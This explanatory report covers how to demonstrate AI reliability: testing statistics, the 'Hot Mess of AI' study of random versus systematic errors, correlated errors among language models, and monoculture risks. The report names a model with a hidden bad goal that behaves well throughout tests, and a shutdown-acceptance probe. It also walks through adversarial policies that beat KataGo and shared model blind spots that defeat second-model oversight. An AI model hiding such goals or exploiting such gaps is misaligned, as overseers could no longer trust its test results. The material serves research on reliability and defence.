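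They also asked whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less.

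Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command-and-control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and ruling that out requires another long period of testing.

Their calculation for a system that has never failed is even more discouraging. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will survive another t hours is

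**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. Anyone more confident must be relying on something besides the test, such as the developer's methods. But even a good track record for those methods adds limited confidence. If a method has produced ten products that all met the target, and the observer again started with no opinion, the chance that the next product will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%.

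Engineers often make hardware reliable by adding spare components. The software equivalent is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing can't show that very reliable versions fail independently, because that would require measuring how often they fail together, which is the same extremely rare event that would make the whole system fail.

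None of this rules out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But engineers learned this by running many copies for years, and that evidence doesn't exist yet when someone must decide whether to turn on the first one. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) warns that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong.

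### Why AI makes the evidence weaker

A test result applies to one version of a system under one set of conditions, and both can change quickly for AI. An agent might make three million decisions without a harmful mistake and then receive a new model. The old record is still relevant if the new model behaves similarly, but there is no accepted way to measure similarity for this purpose. Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about ordinary software.

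The agent's surroundings also change. Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies move databases, update tools and revise the documents an agent reads. Even without such changes, results from one workplace may not apply to another. A billing agent tested on a hospital's routine claims could do much worse at a clinic that handles mostly disputed claims.

Random testing is also a poor way to find rare, dangerous cases. Suppose such a case comes up once in 100,000 tasks and the agent gets it wrong half the time. A test of 10,000 random tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the case entirely. The agent could get a perfect score and still make one dangerous mistake per 200,000 tasks.

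The rule of three can mislead because it assumes independent trials. If a developer produces 3,000 test tasks by changing the names and dates in 100 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. A test with no errors would then support an upper bound on the error rate of about 3%, not 0.1%. Testers must also judge whether each answer is right, which is much harder for a treatment plan than for an arithmetic problem.

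### Other sources of evidence

Because waiting 400 years is impractical, Kalra and Paddock called for new ways to demonstrate safety. The trade publication GlobalSpec, reporting on their study, listed possibilities including accelerated testing, simulators and pilot studies.

Accelerated testing works best for systems that make decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that makes ten decisions a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target, while one that makes a decision once a day would need 1.3 years. They warned that tests of slower systems usually take longer to run. Still, AI agents often make consequential decisions minutes or hours apart, and developers can test thousands of copies at once. If running and grading a test costs $1, showing that an agent makes fewer than one harmful mistake per million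 decisions would cost $3 million, and showing that it makes fewer than one per billion would cost $3 billion.

Developers can also test dangerous cases more often than they occur in real life. In the earlier example, 3,000 clean trials of the case that comes up once in 100,000 tasks would suggest that it causes no more than about one mistake per 100 million tasks. Random testing would need 300 million tasks to include as many examples of that case. But developers can only test this way if they know that the case exists, roughly how common it is and how to produce realistic versions of it.

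Simulation has a similar weakness. Suppose a simulator reproduces 99.99% of the situations an agent will meet, and the agent fails in half of the rest. Even if the agent never fails in simulation, it will fail about once in 20,000 real situations. More simulated hours won't reveal these failures, so developers need real data to find out what the simulator leaves out.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise description. Good medical judgement is hard to describe precisely, but a small program that stops a drug pump from exceeding a set rate is much easier to describe. The proof would show that the AI system controlling the pump couldn't exceed the limit, but not that it had chosen the right dose. Littlewood and Strigini warned that proofs can contain errors, and that they apply to a description of the system rather than to the system itself. A mistaken limit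 or a faulty valve could still hurt the patient.

Such safeguards can also lower the reliability required of the software itself, the topic of Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* If a separate safeguard stops 99% of dangerous failures before they do harm, the software can fail 100 times as often without causing more accidents. The developer then has to show that the safeguard works on the failures this system produces.

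Limited deployment provides the most realistic evidence, but it puts people at risk. After n decisions without a harmful mistake, an error rate of 3/n is still possible. At that rate, the next n decisions would include about three harmful mistakes, and expanding to 10n would bring about 30. Careful expansion is therefore reasonable when people can recover from a few early mistakes. RAND notes that putting imperfect self-driving cars on the road might help them improve faster and save more lives, but that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

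### Reliability standards for AI agents

Rabanser and four colleagues suggest that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure will probably need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, which they consider far beyond current agents. They give this range in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They recommend that organisations set minimum scores before moving an agent out of testing, and that they retest it regularly because updates can change its reliability. They also ask NIST to match reliability requirements to the consequences of failure, as IEC 61508 does.

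These recommendations are sensible, but the percentages need a unit. An agent that takes 1,000 consequential actions a day with 99.999% reliability per action would still fail about once every 100 days. The researchers' tests, described earlier, were also much too small to certify an agent at these levels. Even if an agent's 955 attempts were independent and all succeeded, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.3%, while 99.9% reliability requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%.

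The same group's second submission, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as averages. It also warns against treating a single run as evidence that an agent can do something reliably. Both documents are proposals to NIST and are not binding.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an agent to prescribe drugs without review and will accept at most one dangerous prescription per million. To show convincingly that the agent meets this limit, the hospitals would need to define "dangerous" in advance, keep the agent unchanged during the test and choose cases that represent their own patients. By the rule of three, they would need three million cases with no dangerous prescriptions. If a separate dose checker reliably blocked nine out of ten of this agent's dangerous prescriptions,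 300,000 such cases would be enough.

At five minutes per case, pharmacists would spend 25,000 hours checking the answers, which is a year's full-time work for about 12 people. If the developer replaced the model every three months and the hospitals repeated the whole test each time, the hospitals would need about 50 full-time pharmacists to keep the evidence up to date.

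## Whether errors become random or systematic as models improve

Suppose a prescribing agent recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in a thousand. If these errors are random, the hospital can ask the agent several times about each patient and use the most common answer, which will usually be right. But if the agent always misjudges the same rare kind of patient, it will recommend the same wrong dose however often the hospital asks.

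### Bias and variance

Two models could each average 20 wrong answers on a set of 100 four-option questions. Model A always gets the same 80 right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random.

Statisticians describe the difference with two quantities. Write each answer as a row of zeros with a 1 for the chosen option, and average the rows over many attempts at the same question. Bias² is the squared distance between this average and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between a single attempt and the average. Together they make up the error:

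**error = bias² + variance**

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its failures are nearly all inconsistent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a single attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate after a vote over nine attempts | 20% | about 0.3% |
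| Bias², added over 100 questions | 40 | 5.3 |
| Variance, added over 100 questions | 0 | 34.7 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.87 |

The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a related measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, but the researchers report similar patterns with the version shown here.

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents. This pairing doesn't quite fit this report's definition of a mistake. The grid agent that lacks a maintenance record has good intentions but would overload the same line on every attempt, so its error would be all bias.

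### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea goes back to a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later co-wrote the paper. He doubted that a superintelligent system would single-mindedly pursue one goal, since people are the most intelligent animals and are often inconsistent and self-defeating. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

He tested this by asking 14 scientists he knew for their opinions. Some of them listed 60 machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each broad category, entries ranked as more intelligent also tended to rank as less coherent.

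The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that clever behaviour might look incoherent because people can't follow the reasons for it. He called the survey a pilot. It is best read as a source of the hypothesis, since it measures opinions about machines rather than their behaviour.

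### What the experiments found

For the 2026 paper, the researchers gave models each task at least 30 times. They used graduate-level science questions from GPQA and general knowledge questions from MMLU. They also used SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They tested three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and compared different sizes of the open models Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

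Their most consistent finding was that variance accounted for a larger share of error on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on coding tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning length were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

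The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Total error fell with scale, as Hägele and colleagues stress in their summary, because both bias and variance fell. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias.

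The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, in this case a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Each model then had to produce 2,048 steps in a row, continuing from its own previous steps. Larger models ended closer to the target, but as size increased, systematic error (bias) fell much faster than random error (variance).

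Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities on GPQA across up to 32 attempts. Each doubling of the number of attempts halved the variance but left the bias unchanged.

They infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about systems that developers have trained to consistently pursue a badly chosen goal. The researchers did this work in summer 2025 with models already released by then, so the results describe systems more than a year behind current ones.

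### Objections to the measure

The paper drew heavy criticism online, much of it about the word "incoherence", which refers to the share of a model's error due to variance. This share doesn't depend on how much error there is. If a model's error falls from 10 to 1 while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 90%, its variance falls from 5 to 0.9 and its bias from 5 to 0.1. The model has improved on both, yet its "incoherence" has nearly doubled. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent because its answers have no variance.

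One of the authors agreed about the broken model, and another said the term had caused confusion because the study covered only one aspect of coherence. They revised the paper to say "error-incoherence" and the blog post to clarify that the ratio is separate from total error. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses the older term.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem with the main measure, error-incoherence. When a model's most common answer is right, the measure counts practically all of the model's error as variance, however rarely it errs. When they ran invented answers through the original code, a model that was right eight times out of nine on every question scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

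The simpler measure in the table above has a milder version of this problem. If there are two possible answers and the model gets one question right with probability p, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Dividing the second by the first gives

**error-incoherence = p**

On a single question, the ratio equals the model's accuracy, so a model that improves from 10% to 90% becomes nine times as "incoherent". Over many such questions, the ratio is the chance that a model which has just given a wrong answer would get the same question right on another try. This helps estimate how many errors a retry could fix, but it is very different from what most people mean by incoherence.

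Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data using four other measures, including how often two attempts disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three open families. They found the same on GPQA. This is good evidence that the larger models were less erratic, and that much of the apparent rise in incoherence came from better accuracy on hard questions.

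### Objections to the conclusions

Critics also doubted that the experiments could reveal anything about the goals of a superintelligent system. The smallest models in the optimiser experiment had a lot of bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different goal. A model with a hidden bad goal might also behave well throughout the tests, so its bias wouldn't show.

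One author replied that the question was how a powerful but imperfect model would fall short, and that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would count as biased. He expected measured trends to predict this better than thought experiments do. Error trends have often continued over very large increases in scale, which is a fair reason to measure them. But copying one optimiser on one kind of surface is very different from running a company, and a hidden goal adds to measured bias only if a test gets the model to act on it. Another author accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

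The finding about longer reasoning has a different weakness. As one critic pointed out, a short argument might make only one option look plausible, while a longer one could make a case for several. The greater spread of answers would then come from the question rather than from models losing track of their reasoning. The paper's own results give another reason for caution, because error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the reasoning budget themselves. Perhaps models reason for longer on attempts that are already going badly.

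### Later evidence

Newer models seem fairly consistent, at least on clear questions. Graham and colleagues put 175 questions to 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and asked each question 20 times. The questions either had an obvious good answer or involved high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Another model grouped the answers to each question into incompatible positions. On 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model tested, all 20 answers were compatible.

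This test doesn't replicate the earlier study. A model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would get a perfect score. The researchers also turned reasoning off for most of the models that had it, including the newest, so the test has little bearing on long reasoning. Even a model that contradicts itself one time in fifty is quite likely to give 20 compatible answers to a question.

Other work suggests that reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, leaving each model otherwise unchanged. Across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA, the chance rose from 65% to 77%. The pattern also held when the analysis was limited to problems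 the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems to analyse.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems that a model got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. Errors can become rarer even as the variance share rises. Suppose that without reasoning, a model gets a problem right 10% of the time and spreads its wrong answers over three options. With reasoning, it gets the problem right 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Its errors are now fewer and more alike, but its error-incoherence is higher because a second attempt is more likely to be right.

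Larger models may not avoid repeated errors either. According to Althoubi, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that larger models gave the same wrong answer on all 15 attempts about as often as smaller ones, or more often.

### When voting works

Voting picks the most common answer, so it can help even if a model is usually wrong. A correct answer that appears in 30% of attempts will win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered widely enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an older example in which a vote over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

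But if a model gives the right answer 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 attempts will be right only about 1% of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found many milder cases. Two small models did worse on 57% and 66% of 198 hard science questions when they voted over 64 attempts instead of answering once. Their average accuracy still rose by 3 to 4 percentage points because they gained a great deal on a few questions, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the harm from voting.

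Consistent behavior can also give people false confidence. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents which behaved consistently were more often right overall. On the hardest tasks, however, agents were marked wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where they behaved consistently. About 30% of those 52 results were marking errors, so the agents were actually wrong in roughly 36 of the 61 cases.

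### Actions that nobody can undo

A vote has to take place before anyone acts on the answer. A hospital can collect nine recommended doses and give the patient the most common one, but an agent can't send nine payments to different accounts and then keep only the most common. Hägele and colleagues also note that combining attempts is difficult for agents because they usually can't undo their actions and try again.

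An agent could still vote on each step before taking it. Suppose a job has 100 irreversible steps and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. Without voting, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. If the errors are random, a vote over three attempts at each step lowers that chance to about 3%. If half the errors are systematic, it falls only to about 40%, and more attempts would hardly help.

Voting on actions is also harder than voting on multiple-choice answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied 1,140 agent runs and found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. Most of the differences were harmless on the tasks in the study. A voting system for payments would have to ignore differences in the wording of the reference line but catch differences in the account number. Rehearsing the whole job in a copy of the real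 system would avoid some of these problems if the copy was accurate.

### What this means for severity

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures how errors vary, but not how much harm they would do. On its multiple-choice tests, a wrong answer counts the same whether the question is about chemistry or history. The comparison with industrial accidents therefore describes how a system might fail, but leaves open how serious the consequences would be.

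If two systems have the same error rate and their mistakes do the same harm on average, expected harm is the same whether the errors are random or systematic. But a tester who finds a systematic error can reproduce it and check that a fix works, though the system will get every such case wrong until it is fixed. A random error may disappear when the tester tries again. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, which seems right for frequent errors, but a random error that occurs in one action per million could easily go unnoticed in thousands of tests.

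A false belief that persists through a long plan can direct hundreds of steps towards the same harmful result, whereas random errors are less likely to all push in one direction. This is some reason to expect systematic errors to cause more of the harm that takes many steps to build up. But a random error can still cause harm when one step is enough, as when an agent opens the wrong valve.

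## Blind spots in superhuman systems and errors shared by many copies

A system can be far better than any person at a task and still make systematic errors that a beginner would avoid. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

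### How an opponent found KataGo's blind spot

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against frozen copies of KataGo. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with no knowledge of the game and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it began to win.

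The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and its strength depends partly on the number of "visits" in this search. The researchers estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, yet at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. At 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

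The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo by steering the game into one kind of position that KataGo misjudges and people handle easily. The trick is easy to learn because a person doesn't have to outplay KataGo anywhere else on the board. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

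KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of each game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A safeguard that brings in help only when the system's confidence is low would not have triggered.

### Attempts to remove it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the trick.

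Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own training on such positions, which had continued. Another was nine rounds of training in which the adversary and KataGo took turns to improve. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each:

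| Defence | KataGo's or new program's visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new adversaries still used some form of ring. The one that won 91% of its games used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, although another won 42% against the same defence at 65,536.

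Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because the new type of network had it too. In self-play, a program may never meet an opponent that plays differently. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. The newest KataGo network they tested was from May 2024, so it is unclear whether later ones have the same weakness.

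### What a worst-case search says about ordinary use

The adversary's 97.3% win rate measures how often KataGo loses to an opponent that aims for the blind spot in every game, not how often it blunders in ordinary play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw. If such a position came up in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary games, the flaw would almost never affect ordinary users, even though a determined opponent could win almost every time.

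KataGo shows that a system can perform far above human level and still make gross errors, but not how common such errors are. The researchers acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to beat.

Situations that expose a blind spot can also go from rare to common when conditions change. Once people knew about the ring, they used it to beat several other leading Go programs. Even without an opponent, an AI agent could run into its blind spot more often if its work changes, or if its search for highly rated plans leads it to plans it has overrated.

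The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. It won far more often against KataGo, but a player that weak should have won no games against either of the others. A KataGo user who asked one of these programs for a second opinion might therefore get the same wrong answer.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

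Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 fault in 10,000. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 1 in 100, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if each checker misses a fraction p of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If two checkers each miss 1% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 1 fault in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises that to about 1 in 900. Misses can be correlated even when the checkers have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose 2% of faults are hard to see, and each checker independently misses half of those and none of the rest. Each checker still misses 1% overall, but both miss 1 fault in 200.

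The 27-program experiment that Butler and Finelli described shows how large the effect can be. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write the programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

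The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the paper's statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from the two universities often failed together. Programs with different faults could also fail on the same difficult case.

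Critics argued that the students hadn't followed a rigorous enough process. The two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a group led by NASA had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities. They had never claimed that voting was useless. On average, a vote among three of their programs failed on 40 cases per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If three programs had each failed independently on 700 cases per million, the vote would have failed on only about 1.5 per million.

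AI has made this old research relevant again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with many versions of the same program. Whether that improves reliability depends on how often the models that write or check the code make the same mistakes.

### Whether better language models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with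 13% at random.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for features such as having the same developer. When one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, agreement rose by about 5 percentage points on the first leaderboard but only about 1 point on the second.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers first calculated how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

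**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

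Shared errors can become rarer even as they make up a larger share of each model's errors. In an invented example, two weak models are each wrong on 40% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 8%. Two better models are each wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 4%. Shared errors have halved, but the second model now repeats 40% of the first one's errors, up from 20%. Adding a second model therefore catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes, although there are fewer to catch.

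#### Objections to the measures

Models may also make the same errors because some questions are hard for all of them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the extra correlation shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticising his own earlier result. Goel and colleagues had checked for difficulty in a simpler way and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

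The adjustment can also hide errors that models share. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right.

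If a hospital uses a second model to check prescriptions, nobody catches an error that both models make, whatever the cause, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a quirk of their training, a different kind of model could help. If the case is hard for any model, the hospital probably needs more information about the patient, or a specialist.

#### Newer evidence on other tasks

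Later studies also find many shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because the vote included weaker models and nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked.

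Models' errors may be even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that combining rough numerical estimates from 15 models hardly reduced their average bias, which should have become almost four times smaller if the models' biases were independent.

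These studies suggest that different models are poor substitutes for independent experts on several kinds of task. They don't show that the problem grows with capability, because they mostly compare models at one point in time.

### One error or one repair for everyone

Many organisations use the same model, and its copies have even more in common than models from different companies. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a scheduling failure each day. If they use independent systems, about one hospital has a failure each day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If they all use one model with a flaw that affects every hospital at once, all 1,000 fail together on about 1 day in 1,000, and none can take another's patients.

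When copies fail together, the average number of failures stays the same, but the harm may be greater. Suppose there is one failure a day on average, and each costs $10,000 when neighbours can help and $1 million when they can't. Failing together then raises the average daily cost from $10,000 to $1 million. Copies of a model can share a flaw and still fail on different days. They fail together only if something triggers the flaw everywhere at once, such as a faulty update, a particular date, or a power cut like the one that stalled many self-driving cars.

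When many firms share a model, some of the harm comes from rejected applicants losing the chance that another firm will judge them differently. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. If all the firms had used one model with the same ranking, 75% would have got none. Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since some applicants may suit the job badly. In another simulation, firms made the best hires by using the latest models, which were more accurate than randomly chosen ones but made more similar errors.

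Sharing a model also means people have to find each flaw only once. Suppose a flaw causes one error per million decisions, and a developer needs 50 reports to identify it and then one day to fix it. If a single model makes 100 million decisions a day, the fix is ready after a day and a half, and the flaw has caused about 150 errors. If 1,000 separately built models divide the same work equally and each has its own flaw, each developer waits 500 days for enough reports. By then the flaws have caused about 50,000 errors in total.

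Sharing a model helps with errors that arrive one at a time and that people report, but a quick repair is little use if the first error hits everyone at once. A central repair can also be incomplete. KataGo's developer changed one training run, and every later network could resist the original attack, but they were all vulnerable to new versions of it. The change didn't protect anyone who kept an old network.

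### Measuring whether errors are becoming more shared

A good test of whether models increasingly share errors would give successive generations the same realistic tasks, with answers that experts have checked carefully. For each pair of models from different developers, researchers would record what share of one model's harmful errors the other also made or failed to catch. Even if that share rose from one generation to the next, the total number of shared errors could fall, so researchers should report both.

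They would need to include a varied group of older models and human experts in every comparison, so that a weakness shared by all the new models wasn't mistaken for a hard question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar adjustment by measuring how often other models choose each question's wrong answers.

Researchers can't tell from testing a model how many people an error will reach, because that depends on how many people use the model. They would need incident records that give the model version, the number of organisations affected on the same day and the time until most of them received the fix. If a typical fault began to affect more organisations before they got the fix, shared errors would be more dangerous than before, even if different models' mistakes had become less alike.

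## Errors that come from chance and missing data

Some cases are hard for every model because nobody has the information needed to get them right. The outcome may depend on chance or on a difference too small to measure, or nobody may have recorded the fact that mattered. This uncertainty is called irreducible because it remains however well a system uses the information available.

### Chance

Suppose a drug works for 70% of patients with an illness, and nothing in their records distinguishes the patients it will help. A system that has to predict whether the drug will work for a given patient does best by always answering yes, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. If it answered yes for a random 70% of patients to match the overall rate, it would be wrong 42% of the time.

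New information can lower the error rate. Suppose a genetic test shows that the drug works 95% of the time in two thirds of patients and 20% of the time in the rest. A system with the test results would answer yes for the first group and no for the second, and would be wrong 10% of the time instead of 30%. A more intelligent system might invent the test, but it couldn't achieve the same reduction by thinking harder about the old records.

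### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the starting state grows roughly exponentially. If δ is the initial measurement error and λ is its growth rate, the error after time t is about δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest tolerable error, which happens at

**t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)**

The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and the improvement adds about ten days.

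*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a game with three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the next. If two balls start on slightly different paths, they hit the curved surface at slightly different angles, so each bounce makes the gap between them at least five times as wide. A gap the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough that one ball could hit a bumper squarely while the other missed it. By the same arithmetic, a launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would make about 6 bounces predictable. Making it 10,000 times more accurate, about as far as quantum physics allows, would add only about 6 more.

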